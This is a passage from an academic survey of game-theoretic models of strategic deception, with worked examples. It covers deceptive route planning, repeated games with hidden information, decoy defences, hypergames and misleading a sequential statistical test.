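Only Attackers bound for B benefit. Those bound for A still face 5 units, and they drive an extra kilometre two thirds of the time to give the others cover. An Attacker that already knows it is going to A has no reason of its own to drive further, so the mixture makes more sense as a standing policy for a fleet, chosen before anyone knows the destinations. The mixture would still hold with a small penalty on distance. If the Attacker also lost 0.1 units in fuel per kilometre, the Defender could make it indifferent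 again by reinforcing A 45 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent, when the Attacker is on the road to the bridge.

The Defender's rule requires only the map and knowledge of which goal is likelier, not how much likelier it is or how the Attacker tends to behave. The rule guarantees at least 3.8 units on average against any Attacker. The prior matters more to the Attacker. If 90 percent of Attackers were bound for A, those Attackers would cross the bridge only one time in nine, and deception would save 0.3 units on average instead of 1.2.

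### Comparison with the earlier methods

Rostobaya and colleagues compared their strategies with the fixed-rule approach on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and the same 60–40 prior. In equilibrium, the Defender gets 15 units at the true goal if it is the more likely one and 6 if it is not, for an average of 11.4.

They then tried a Defender who infers the destination by the detour rule and reinforces whichever goal it thinks is more likely. This Defender got 11 units against the same Attacker. The gap of 0.4 understates the Defender's weakness, because the Attacker wasn't trying to exploit its mistake. Against this Defender, the Attacker lost 15 units on one of its two routes to the more likely goal and 5 on the other, yet it took the worse route a third of the time. An Attacker who knew about the fixed rule could always take the better route, and the Defender's average would fall to 9.

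The older route-choosing methods also did worse than the equilibrium against the equilibrium Defender. Rostobaya and colleagues tested them on 20-by-20 grids with obstacles on up to 40 percent of the squares, using 200 random maps for each density. Ambiguous routes came closer to the equilibrium than exaggerated ones. On maps without obstacles, the Defender with the detour rule behaved identically to the equilibrium Defender, so it did equally well.

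Obstacles made deception less valuable on average, but they also made its value vary more. Deception helps most on maps where the routes to the two goals stay together for a long time. If the routes split immediately, the best plan may be to drive straight to the true goal.

The solution relies on the simplifying assumptions that there are only two goals, the Defender can't block the Attacker, and only the Attacker has a secret. Pan and colleagues allow more goals in their game with decoy sites.

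### Opponents who block the road

Suttle and colleagues let the observer interfere during the journey. At some point, the observer puts an obstacle in one of several places, aiming to lengthen the mover's trip as much as possible. They judge the mover's route by how it affects the observer's choice of place.

Suppose the goals are equally far away and the observer can put up one roadblock. A block near A delays a driver bound for A by 10 minutes, and a block near B delays a driver bound for B by 4 minutes. Neither block delays a driver bound for the other goal. If p is the observer's belief in A, the expected delay is 10p minutes from blocking A and 4(1 − p) minutes from blocking B. The observer therefore blocks A if p is above about 0.29.

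A driver bound for A wants to get the observer's belief that A is the destination below 0.29, and gains nothing by lowering it further. A driver who tried to make the observer as uncertain as possible would aim for 0.5 and run into the roadblock.

Suttle and colleagues propose two objectives for the mover. The first, which they compare to ambiguity, is to minimise the delay that the observer expects to cause. In this example, that delay is lowest at a belief of 0.29. The second, which they compare to exaggeration, is to minimise the delay that the observer's chosen block would actually cause this mover.

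They tested both new planners on two grids, against the older planners and a cautious planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle. The results depended on when the observer intervened. Each grid had a "critical deception window" in which the observer's belief was sensitive to the mover's position and the choice of obstacle made a large difference to the trip. The window ran from step 1 to step 5 in the first grid and from step 19 to step 30 in the second. Inside these windows, the new planners mostly did best, although the older ambiguity method did better after step 26 in the second grid. Outside the windows, the results were mixed, and the older methods did best in the first grid.

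The second grid also contained goals that no obstacle could affect. The older planners made long detours to keep these goals plausible, but the detours didn't change the observer's choice. The new planners ignored these goals.

The observer in this model can act, but it still infers the destination by a fixed rule and expects nearly optimal routes. Deception might be less effective against an observer that expected it. In *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, Huang and Zhu (2019) studied a pursuit game in which an evader hides its target. They found that a pursuer who learns by Bayes' rule can largely undo the effect of starting with a manipulated belief.

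### Should the mover care about beliefs or results?

Many of the one-sided planners include the observer's belief in the objective. In an example from *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018), the mover incurs a penalty whenever the adversary guesses its goal correctly. If the size of that penalty doesn't reflect what the adversary can do with a correct guess, the result may be the "deception for the sake of deception" that Pan and colleagues criticise. Pan and colleagues prefer to score the final outcome, as do Shishika and colleagues and Rostobaya and colleagues.

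The small map shows that the two objectives can conflict. If every Attacker crosses the bridge, the Defender learns nothing about their destinations until the last road, but the average loss is 4.0 units. In equilibrium the average loss is only 3.8, even though a third of the Attackers bound for A reveal their destination at the fork. Revealing it does no harm, because the Defender would have reinforced A anyway, and it shortens their route by a kilometre.

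Belief objectives have another problem when the observer knows the mover's strategy. With a 60–40 prior, if the mover reveals nothing, the observer's average belief in the true goal is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A strategy the observer knows can't lower that average, so exaggeration can't push it towards zero.

Belief objectives still make sense when the mover doesn't know what the observer will do. A cash company may not know whether a gang plans an ambush tomorrow or is selling information about the company's routes. It can't calculate the outcome of a game whose moves and payoffs it doesn't know, but it can try to keep its destinations private. Beliefs can also be a reasonable stand-in for results. In the pirate test by Cao and colleagues, the planner that best hid its goal from the observer was also the one the pirates caught least often.

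Belief objectives are also more practical for now, since Cao and colleagues handled five goals on a 100-by-100 grid, whereas the 2025 Bayesian game allows only two. But where the mover knows what its opponent can do, as with the roadblocks, scoring the outcome is clearly better. A company that chooses to protect its privacy should measure that privacy against an observer who has watched its vans for months, because such an observer may see through a route that would fool a newcomer.

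## Revealing private knowledge over a long contest

In a repeated contest, a player with private knowledge reveals some of it each time it uses that knowledge, and an opponent who watches for months sees this happen many times. The player therefore has to decide how much to use and when. If the contest had only one round, the player could use everything it knows, because the opponent would have no later chance to act on what it learned.

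Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on this problem between 1965 and 1968, under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted to understand gradual disarmament talks. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out the basic model. Chance picks one of several payoff tables, with odds that both players know, and only one player learns which table was picked. They then play that table repeatedly. Both see every move, but the uninformed player does not see its payoffs, which could reveal the table. The game is zero-sum, and each player cares about its average payoff over the long run.

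### A secret that is best ignored

One of Aumann and Maschler's examples can be told as a story about a smuggler and a patrol. Each night the smuggler drives one of two roads, north or south, and the patrol watches one of them. A buyer waits at the end of the same road all season, and only the smuggler knows which road it is. The patrol considers the two equally likely. The smuggler earns 1 by taking the buyer's road while the patrol is on the other, and otherwise earns nothing. In the morning, tyre tracks show the patrol which road the smuggler took, but not whether the buyer was there.

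| | Patrol south | Patrol north |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer north, smuggler drives north | 1 | 0 |
| Buyer north, smuggler drives south | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer south, smuggler drives north | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer south, smuggler drives south | 0 | 1 |

In matrix form, the payoffs are diag(1,0) if the buyer is in the north and diag(0,1) if the buyer is in the south.

If there is only one night, the smuggler should drive to the buyer. The patrol can only guess which road to watch, so the smuggler earns 1/2 on average. But if the smuggler does this on the first night of a long season, the patrol reads the tracks and watches the buyer's road from then on, so the smuggler earns nothing afterwards.

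The smuggler can instead choose a road by tossing a coin every night, regardless of where the buyer is. The tracks then reveal nothing about the buyer's location. The smuggler is on the buyer's road half the time and avoids the patrol half the time, and so earns an average of 1/4 a night. In the long run no strategy does better. A smuggler who didn't know where the buyer was would also earn 1/4, so knowing gives no advantage over a long enough season.

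In a short season the secret is worth something, because the smuggler can toss a coin every night until the last and then drive to the buyer. Over n nights this earns an average of (n + 1)/(4n) a night. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, calculated that this plan is optimal for up to three nights. In longer seasons, the smuggler should reveal a little of the secret before the last night, but gains very little by doing so.

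They also had volunteers play the game in pairs, for one to five rounds at a time. In some sessions one player knew the state, and in others neither did. The table shows average payoffs per round, rescaled to match the smuggler's:

| Rounds | Optimal play | Informed volunteers | Volunteers who knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.285 |
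| 4 | 0.321 | 0.309 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.210 |

The informed volunteers could not completely hide what they knew. Their opponents' choices matched the true state more often than they would have under optimal play. Jacquemet and Koessler had considered that knowledge might become a disadvantage in the longer games, but informed players did better than uninformed ones at every length. The longest games lasted only five rounds, though, and the advantage might disappear over fifty rounds.

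### The theorem

Let p be the probability the patrol assigns to the buyer being in the north. If the smuggler ignores the secret, the two sides are in effect playing the average of the two payoff tables, weighted by p, and the value of that game is p(1 − p). In general, u(p) denotes the value of the game in which the informed player does not use what it knows.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. The graph of cav u has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. The smuggler's function, p(1 − p), is already concave, so cav u equals u, and the value at even odds is 1/4.

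The informed player can reach the string because, by the splitting result described earlier, it can give its opponent any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. If u is higher at two beliefs on either side of p than at p, the player can move its opponent's belief to one or the other at random and earn the average of the two values of u.

To see why it can't do better, suppose the opponent knows the informed player's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Its belief before each round then equals its expected belief after that round. The expected sum of the squared changes in its belief over the whole contest is therefore at most p(1 − p). At even odds this bound is 1/4, however many rounds the contest has.

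Renault shows that in each round the expected movement of the opponent's belief equals how much the player's behaviour depends on the secret. So the player can rely heavily on the secret in only a limited number of rounds. In the others it behaves almost as if it knew nothing, and can earn little more than u at the opponent's current belief. The average of u over those beliefs is at most cav u.

The argument also shows how quickly the informed player's average must approach cav u. With two equally likely states, the average over T rounds exceeds cav u by at most M/√T, where M is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs. For the smuggler, this bound is 0.1 after 100 nights. It is loose for short contests. After five nights the bound is 0.45, but the actual excess is about 0.06.

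Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) replaced the long-run average in the theorem with more general payoffs that depend only on how play goes in the long run. The informed player can still guarantee cav u, but they give an example in which the game has no value, so the opponent can't always hold the informed player to that amount.

### Revealing part of a secret

In another of Aumann and Maschler's examples, the informed player does best to reveal some of what it knows. It chooses Top or Bottom, and its opponent chooses Left, Middle or Right. The two states, a and b, are equally likely, and the informed player receives these payoffs:

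| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the opponent knows that the state is a, it plays Middle and loses nothing. If it knows that the state is b, it plays Left and also loses nothing. Full revelation therefore gives the informed player a payoff of 0 in the long run.

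Revealing nothing is no better. If the opponent's belief stays at 1/2, it loses 2 on average by playing Left or Middle, but it loses nothing on average by playing Right, because it loses 2 in one state and gains 2 in the other.

Now suppose the opponent thinks that state a has probability 3/4, and the informed player plays Top. The average costs are:

- Left: 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3
- Middle: 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 = 1
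- Right: 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1

The opponent has to pay at least 1, because it is too confident for the hedge to work but not confident enough for Middle to be safe. By symmetry, it also has to pay at least 1 if its belief in a is 1/4 and the informed player plays Bottom. Plotted against the belief in a, u is shaped like an M, with peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and a dip to 0 at 1/2. The string runs straight from peak to peak, so the long-run value at even odds is 1.

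To get there, the informed player has to choose its row so that Top moves the belief to 3/4 and Bottom moves it to 1/4. Let λ be the overall probability of Top. The posteriors must average to the prior, so

3/4 × λ + 1/4 × (1 − λ) = 1/2

which gives λ = 1/2. The probability that the state is a and the player chooses Top must then be 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. State a itself has probability 1/2, so in state a the player must choose Top with probability (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4. The same calculation for state b gives (1/2 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/4. In 80 contests, the expected counts are:

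| | Top | Bottom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| State b | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The player makes this draw once and then plays the same row in every round. If it drew again each round, its opponent could soon work out the state from how often each row was played.

In ten of the 40 contests in state a, the player commits itself to Bottom and loses nothing by it, even though Bottom never earns more than Top against the same column in that state. While the player keeps to one row, the opponent can split its play evenly between the two columns where it expects to lose least. In state a, Top then earns the average of 0 and 2, and Bottom earns the average of 4 and −2, so both earn 1.

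The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* split the judge's belief in the same way, but relied on a rule requiring honest reports. The informed player here needs no such rule because the randomisation is already optimal in a zero-sum game.

Jacquemet and Koessler also tested this game, with different payoff units. In the original units, their informed volunteers earned between about 0.97 and 1.17 a round in games of three to five rounds, where optimal play gives exactly 1. In two-round games they earned nearly 1.5, although optimal play again gives 1, so their opponents must have been defending badly.

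### What the opponent has to know

A patrol reading tyre tracks has no obvious way of knowing the smuggler's strategy, so it can't calculate these beliefs.

It turns out that the opponent can do without this knowledge. Suppose the patrol keeps two running scores. The north score is what the smuggler would have averaged so far if the buyer were in the north, which is the share of nights on which the smuggler drove north and the patrol was in the south. The south score is the reverse. The patrol can work out both from the tracks and its own diary, and it wants to keep both from staying above 1/4:

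- If only the north score is above 1/4, it watches the north road tonight.
- If only the south score is above 1/4, it watches the south road.
- If both are above, it chooses at random, in proportion to how far each is over.
- If neither is above, it can do as it likes.

David Blackwell proved in 1956 that rules of this kind work whatever the other side does, with an expected error that shrinks like 1/√T. Since the smuggler can't average much more than 1/4 in either state, the patrol never needs to guess where the buyer is. It needs to know the payoffs, the initial odds and the smuggler's past moves, but not the smuggler's strategy. One objection to equilibrium models of deception is that real observers rarely know a deceiver's plan. This objection has less force in a long zero-sum contest, because the observer can protect itself just as well without knowing the plan.

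The uninformed player has to know that the informed player may be deceiving it. In the game with the hedge, suppose the uninformed player takes Top as proof of state a and Bottom as proof of state b. An informed player who always lies then earns 4 a round, four times the value of the game. Because the uninformed player never sees its own payoffs, it may never find out. Opponents who learn from past choices by a fixed rule can also be manipulated in this way.

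An informed player has a harder problem when it faces two opponents who can each watch its play against the other. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) gives the example of a country that wants to hide the size of its arsenal from one rival and reveal it to another. If the rivals could not watch each other's games, the country would earn the sum of the two games' separate values. When they can, that sum is the most it can earn. Pahl gives a condition under which the country can still earn the full sum, and an example in which it can't.

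### Noise that hides early moves

Aumann and Maschler's players are patient and see each other's moves perfectly. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) relaxes both assumptions. In one example, an attacker prepares to invade at one of two places, A or B. Its forces suit the terrain better at one of them, and only the attacker knows which. The attacker divides a flow M of resources between the two places, while the defender, who sees these preparations imperfectly, divides its own. The invasion happens at a random time, when the weather allows.

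Let Δ be the flow of resources going to A minus the flow going to B, and let p be the share of the defence at A. The attacker earns at the rate

Δ(1 − 2p + ξ) if A suits it better, and Δ(1 − 2p − ξ) if B does

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the advantage of the right terrain. The defender sees the running total of Δ plus random noise with variance σ² per unit of time. The noise doesn't hide the secret for ever, but it takes time to see through, and the attacker can use that time.

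How much it should hold back depends on a single number, which Anderson and Smith call the deception parameter:

ψ = rσ²/M²

Here r is the interest rate plus the chance per unit of time that the contest ends. The paper's introduction describes the denominator as the resource bound, but the formula uses the bound squared. The ratio M²/σ² measures how quickly an all-out effort becomes detectable through the noise, so ψ compares the player's impatience with how quickly such an effort would reveal what the player knows.

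The results below come from the formulas in the paper's appendix and assume the defender thinks the two places are equally likely. The last column compares the attacker's average discounted payoff with what it would earn if the defender could see nothing.

| ψ | Share of resources at the better place | Defender's beliefs for which the attacker holds back in both states | Payoff compared with perfect secrecy |
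|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56 percent | Practically all | 6 percent |
| 0.1 | 68 percent | 3 to 97 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.5 | 88 percent | 36 to 64 percent | 38 percent |
| 1 | 100 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 | 100 percent | None | 80 percent |

When ψ is close to zero, the attacker behaves almost as if it didn't know the terrain, and earns almost nothing from knowing it. This agrees with Aumann and Maschler's theorem, since an attacker who ignores the terrain earns 0 at every belief, and the string over a flat line is the same flat line. As ψ grows, the attacker leans further towards the better place. For ψ below 1, it holds back over a middle range of beliefs, which Anderson and Smith call the confounding region. Outside that range, if the defender's belief favours the wrong place, the attacker puts everything into the better one. The region disappears once ψ reaches 1, and the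 attacker then behaves at every belief as it would in a one-off contest. Its payoff keeps rising as ψ increases beyond 1 because the defender learns more slowly relative to the time that matters.

The expected time until the defender becomes certain of the secret is infinite, but the attacker uses up most of its advantage much sooner. When resources are very large and the defender starts with even beliefs, the attacker can expect to earn 99 percent of the secret's value in a little over 1.5/r years, where r is the interest rate. At a rate of 10 percent, that is about 15 years. Anderson and Smith mention that Bernie Madoff's fraud also lasted 15 years, but the match depends on the rate they chose. If there were also a 10 percent chance each year that the contest would end, the figure would be about seven and a half years.

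The defender could try to shorten this by spying. For someone deciding alone, a very small amount of such information is worth almost nothing, so the best choice is to gather a lot or none. In this model, each piece the defender learns also makes the attacker more cautious, so for middling beliefs the first pieces are the most valuable, as long as ψ is below about 8.16. Anderson and Smith apply this to war inconsistently. They say that a little spying is often worthwhile in wartime because conflicts last long enough to keep ψ low, but also that the model predicts no small-scale espionage in wartime because tight resources make ψ high. They do not estimate ψ for any war.

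The attacker can use resources to add noise, as the Allies did with fake radio traffic before D-Day. When resources are large, this is most worthwhile while the defender is most uncertain, so the attacker should add the most noise early. It must add the same amount whichever place it prefers, because the defender can measure the noise level immediately and would learn the preference from any difference. More noise raises the attacker's payoff on average over the two possible preferences, but can lower it for one of them, because a defender who is already fairly sure of the truth responds by favouring the place it suspects even more strongly.

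Noise can also be more valuable when opponents are short-lived. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces Aumann and Maschler's single opponent with a succession of opponents who each play briefly. The informed player still earns cav u if these opponents see past actions perfectly, but if they see them imperfectly, it can sometimes earn strictly more than it could against one long-lived opponent.

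Anderson and Smith's defender knows that an attacker exists, but in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, Noor and Payró (2026) study a prey animal that doesn't know whether there is a predator in the forest. The predator can move while the forest makes a natural sound, or step during a silence and make a sound itself. If the prey initially has little suspicion, there can be an equilibrium in which the predator moves only during natural sounds and leaves no trace. If the prey is suspicious, the predator has to step during silences too. The prey then expects a dangerous forest to be very noisy, so a single silence reassures it, and the predator can go back to moving only during natural sounds. In the class of equilibria they examine, a predator that makes extra noise reveals itself through streaks, in which each sound makes another more likely.

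### A defender who guards the wrong site on purpose

In the grid game of Pan and colleagues, the attacker sees every unit that the defender places. No noise obscures the placements, so the defender has to create any doubt itself. In the path-planning games, a traveller's route gave away its destination, whereas here the attacker travels and the defender's placements give away information.

In their example, a 4-by-4 grid contains two sites, Asset 0 and Asset 1, and only one is real. The defender knows which. The attacker starts out assigning a probability of 0.2 to Asset 0 being real and 0.8 to Asset 1. At each step, the attacker moves and the defender adds one unit to either site. The defender earns 1 for each unit at the real asset and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it. The game ends when the attacker reaches either site or time runs out.

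The defender randomises where it places its first unit. It chooses Asset 0 with probability 0.71 if Asset 0 is real and 0.16 if Asset 1 is real. The prior probability that Asset 0 is real is 0.2, so in 1,000 games the first unit goes to Asset 0 in 142 games where that asset is real and 128 where it is a decoy. An attacker who sees the unit go there should believe that Asset 0 is real with probability 142/270, or about 0.53. If the first unit goes to Asset 1 instead, that probability falls to about 0.08. The defender therefore splits the prior of 0.2 into 0.53 and 0.08, much as Aumann and Maschler's informed player split 1/2 into 3/4 and 1/4.

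On one of the paths that Pan and colleagues trace, the defender goes on placing units at Asset 0 whichever asset is real. The attacker learns nothing more, and arrives with a belief of 0.53 at the square where it has to choose. From there the defender's payoffs are:

| Attacker heads for | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real | Average at a belief of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
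| Asset 1 | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The attacker has no reason to prefer either site, whereas at a belief of exactly 0.5 it would prefer Asset 1, because the defender's average loss would be 10.5 if the attacker headed there and 9 if it headed for Asset 0. As with the roadblocks in the path-planning games, which belief matters depends on what the opponent can do with it.

The defender's expected payoff over the whole game is −16.68. It would be −20.6 if everyone knew which asset was real, so the secret improves the defender's result by 19 percent.

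Pan and colleagues find these strategies with a linear programme, as Fuchs and Khargonekar did for the bribed informants. In a game with many steps, the defender's early choices determine the attacker's later beliefs, and the later payoffs depend on those beliefs multiplied by the defender's later choices. A linear programme cannot include products of unknowns, so Pan and colleagues replace each product with a single unknown, the joint probability that the defender has a given type, that the game has followed a given history, and that the defender now makes a given placement. These probabilities only have to add up correctly from one step to the next, which is a linear condition. Dividing one of these probabilities by another then recovers the defender's strategy.

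The attacker's programme is the dual of the defender's, and the only beliefs it uses are the initial odds. The attacker looks for the plan that limits the defender's best payoff for each type, averaged over those odds. Like the patrol with its two scores, the attacker can protect itself without working out what each placement reveals about the defender's type. The drawback is that the programme has separate unknowns for every possible history, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the length of the game.

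The example illustrates Pan and colleagues' argument that rewarding deception for its own sake lowers performance. When Asset 0 is real, the defender wastes its first unit on the decoy 29 percent of the time, which is worthwhile only because of how the attacker will choose later. They did not test a defender with a separate reward for deceiving, but the game with the hedge supports their argument. In that game, an informed player rewarded for keeping its opponent as uncertain as possible would stay silent and earn 0 a round instead of 1.

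They tested other defenders against the equilibrium attacker. One that always guards the real asset gets −16.68, the same as the equilibrium defender, and one that always guards the decoy gets −16.88, so deception seems to matter little against this attacker. It matters more when the attacker adapts. An attacker who knows that the defender always guards the real asset can identify that asset from the first unit, and the defender's payoff falls to −20.6.

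Attackers can be too predictable as well. An attacker that always takes a shortest path to Asset 1, the likelier site, does as well against the equilibrium defender as the equilibrium attacker does. But a defender who knew this could stop using the decoy, put every unit at the real asset, and improve its payoff from −16.68 to −16.

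## Misleading an opponent who learns by a fixed rule

An observer that learns by a fixed rule can be as easy to exploit as an attacker that always heads for the likelier site, because its opponent can predict how it will respond. For example, a defender may infer an attacker's goals from past attacks by assuming that attackers don't try to mislead it, or a firm may look for its best price by making small changes and watching its profit. A deceiver who knows the rule can supply misleading data, and an observer that sticks to the rule won't correct for it as a fully rational one would.

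### Two ways to model a mistaken observer

In a hypergame, the players have different games in mind. Bennett developed the idea in the late 1970s, and *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) defines a hypergame as a list of games, one per player. Each game sets out who the player thinks is taking part, and what the player thinks each participant can do and prefers. The survey's example is rock-paper-scissors with a player who doesn't realise that scissors is allowed. In this player's game, paper beats rock and draws with paper, so paper is always the best choice.

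The outcome depends on whether the other player knows about the mistake. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) explains the usual levels of hypergame. In a first-level hypergame, a player misperceives the game and nobody is aware of it. The other player then chooses each of the three moves a third of the time, as usual, and wins as often as it loses. In a second-level hypergame, one player knows about the other's mistake, so it chooses scissors every time and always wins.

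Each player follows an equilibrium of the game it has in mind, and *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) combines these separate solutions to predict the outcome. The player who overlooks scissors leaves it out of the game altogether, rather than giving it a low probability. Equilibrium with full reasoning rules this out because it assumes that everyone knows all the available moves. Hypergame theorists call the result strategic surprise. Their classic case is Bennett and Dando's study of the fall of France in 1940, in which the French did not consider a German attack through the Ardennes. Such a surprise may work only once, because a player who has lost to scissors now knows about that move.

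The mistake can last longer in Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010). Their observers know how each type of opponent behaves on average over a group of situations, but not in each individual situation. They adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know.

Suppose an adviser sends a client ten messages, and only the last one matters. Half of all advisers always tell the truth. The other half tell the truth nine times and then lie. A coarse client knows that dishonest advisers lie in one message out of ten, and assumes that each of their messages has a one-in-ten chance of being a lie. After nine true messages, the client uses Bayes' rule to lower its belief that the adviser is dishonest from 0.5 to 0.9⁹/(1 + 0.9⁹), or 0.28. It therefore expects the last message to be a lie with probability 0.028, when the true probability is 0.5.

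A client who knew the advisers' strategy would learn nothing from the first nine messages, because both types send the same ones. The coarse client is right about the overall rate of lying but badly wrong about the message that matters, which can't happen in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel link the client's error to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character when circumstances explain it better.

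An earlier version, Ettinger and Jehiel's *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), defines deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and exploit them. By this definition, the defender who runs a dummy transmitter against an attacker who knows the odds would not be a deceiver, because the attacker makes no mistaken inference. Ettinger and Jehiel also found that, in their model, building a reputation can benefit a player even in zero-sum games where commitment has no value.

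*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) later tested the theory on volunteers. About 25 percent of the time, senders with bad intentions told the truth until a key period and then lied. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the key period, and the tactic earned senders more than the others observed. This is evidence that not all senders reasoned fully either, since in equilibrium nobody would stick to a tactic that earned less than another. The data fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely.

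### Attackers who distort their own record

Rangers plan patrols partly from records of where poachers have struck. Most earlier work on learning from past attacks assumed that attackers choose whichever target looks best at the time. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who also consider what the defender will learn from their choice.

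In one model, a defender protects some of the targets in each of several rounds. The attacker's type determines how much it values each target, and the defender knows only the probability of each type. Both sides choose at the same time, then see what the other did. After every attack, the defender updates its belief about the attacker's type by Bayes' rule. An attacker lies if it strikes a target other than its best choice for that round.

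A smaller version shows how a player can gain by lying. A ranger can guard one of two areas, north or south, on each of two nights. Half the poachers prefer the north and half the south. A poacher earns 2 by raiding its preferred area and 1 by raiding the other, but nothing if the ranger is there. The ranger wants as few successful raids as possible.

On the first night, the ranger guards each area half the time. A poacher who prefers the north earns 1 on average by raiding it. A ranger who trusts this evidence then guards the north two thirds of the time on the second night, which is the right rate against this type of poacher. The poacher earns 2/3 that night, for a total of 1.67. If the poacher raids the south first, they earn only 1/2 that night, but the ranger wrongly infers that they prefer the south and guards the north only one third of the time on the second night. The poacher then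 earns 4/3 by raiding the north, for a total of 1.83.

If the ranger expects lies, in equilibrium both types of poacher lie half the time on the first night, and the first raid reveals nothing about the poacher's type. Like the police in the bribery game, the ranger still can't simply ignore this evidence, and on the second night it guards the area of the first raid 62.5 percent of the time.

| Poacher | Ranger | Poacher's earnings | Successful raids |
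|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | Trusts the record | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Lies when it pays | Trusts the record | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| Lies when it pays | Expects lies | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues compared the same three combinations in 220 randomly generated games with five targets, two types and three rounds. When the attacker lied and the defender assumed it didn't, the defender lost a lot and the attacker gained a lot. When the defender allowed for lies, most of the loss and gain disappeared. Because the payoffs were random numbers, we can infer little from these games about the size of the loss in any real park.

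The simulations also show that attackers lie most when the defender is quite unsure of their type, because one misleading attack does little to change a belief that is already close to 0 or 1. They lie more when there are more targets, which give them more ways to mislead, and less when the defender has nearly enough guards for every target. With three rounds instead of two, they lie somewhat more in the first, since they have longer to benefit from the false impression. An attacker that did not lie in the first round rarely starts in the second if the defender already thinks its true type is likely.

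Allowing for lies takes a lot of computation. The defender has to solve for both sides' strategies after every possible sequence of attacks. With three rounds and five targets, this took more than 24 minutes. A patrol season has many more rounds, which may be one reason to stay with a simpler rule.

The simpler rule is sometimes safe. Nguyen and colleagues also considered a defender who announces its patrol odds before each round. They proved that a game with two targets, two types and one guard has an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies, provided the defender doesn't randomise over which odds to announce. They don't know whether this extends to larger games.

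### Steering a statistical test

The defender in Nguyen and colleagues' model updates its belief after every attack and never stops updating. A sequential hypothesis test, by contrast, compares two explanations of a stream of data and stops once the evidence for one is strong enough.

Suppose an observer watches a boat that turns left or right once a minute. It turns left half the time on an ordinary trip and three quarters of the time when following a search pattern. The observer tracks the likelihood ratio, the probability of the turns so far under the search pattern divided by their probability on an ordinary trip. Each left turn multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the observer stops when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19, it will be wrong about 5 percent of the time. An ordinary trip takes about 20 minutes to identify. But a captain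 who knows the test and wants to appear to be searching can turn left every time, and the observer will wrongly conclude after eight minutes that the boat is searching.

Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025) modeled a deceiver who must complete a task while steering an opponent's sequential hypothesis test in *Integrating Sequential Hypothesis Testing into Adversarial Games*. They chose a sequential test because it can stop early, which matters when decisions are urgent. They expanded the model in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

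The deceiver controls a vehicle with velocity V and position Y, both subject to random noise:

dV = α dt + noise

dY = (V + β) dt + noise

It chooses the acceleration α and a nudge β, which moves the vehicle directly. It aims to keep V close to a planned schedule and finish at a target velocity. Each deviation adds a penalty proportional to its square, as do α and β. This is called a linear-quadratic problem because the equations of motion are linear and the penalties are quadratic. In such problems, the best controls are linear functions of the current velocity and position, and a computer can find their coefficients quickly by solving a system of differential equations.

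The job itself gives the vehicle no reason to nudge, so its best β is zero. The test therefore compares two hypotheses. One is that β is zero, and the other is that β follows a pattern m, which in the simplest version is the position Y multiplied by some function of time, f. Let L be the likelihood ratio for the whole trip, with larger values favouring the pattern. The vehicle minimises

cost of the job − λ × (expected value of log L)

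where λ is the weight it puts on misleading the test.

The formula for the expected value of log L can be rearranged to show what the vehicle has to do:

expected log L = (1/2σ²) × expected total over the trip of [β² − (β − m)²]

Here σ is the size of the noise in the position. The evidence favours the pattern if the nudges are closer to m than to zero, and it is balanced if the vehicle nudges exactly half as hard as the pattern. At the largest λ the model allows, the vehicle copies the pattern exactly.

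Zhou and colleagues simulated 10,000 trips for each of several weights, with a pattern that oscillates:

| Weight on misleading the test (λ) | Cost of the job | Expected log L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −96.98 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78.14 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −69.55 |

The paper presents this as a trade-off between doing the job well and deceiving effectively. But at −69.55, the evidence still overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that the vehicle isn't nudging at all, since a test with 5 percent errors stops at about −2.9. The vehicle has quadrupled the cost of its job without changing the test's result. The nudges are much too weak because the highest weight in the table is only 12 percent of the maximum.

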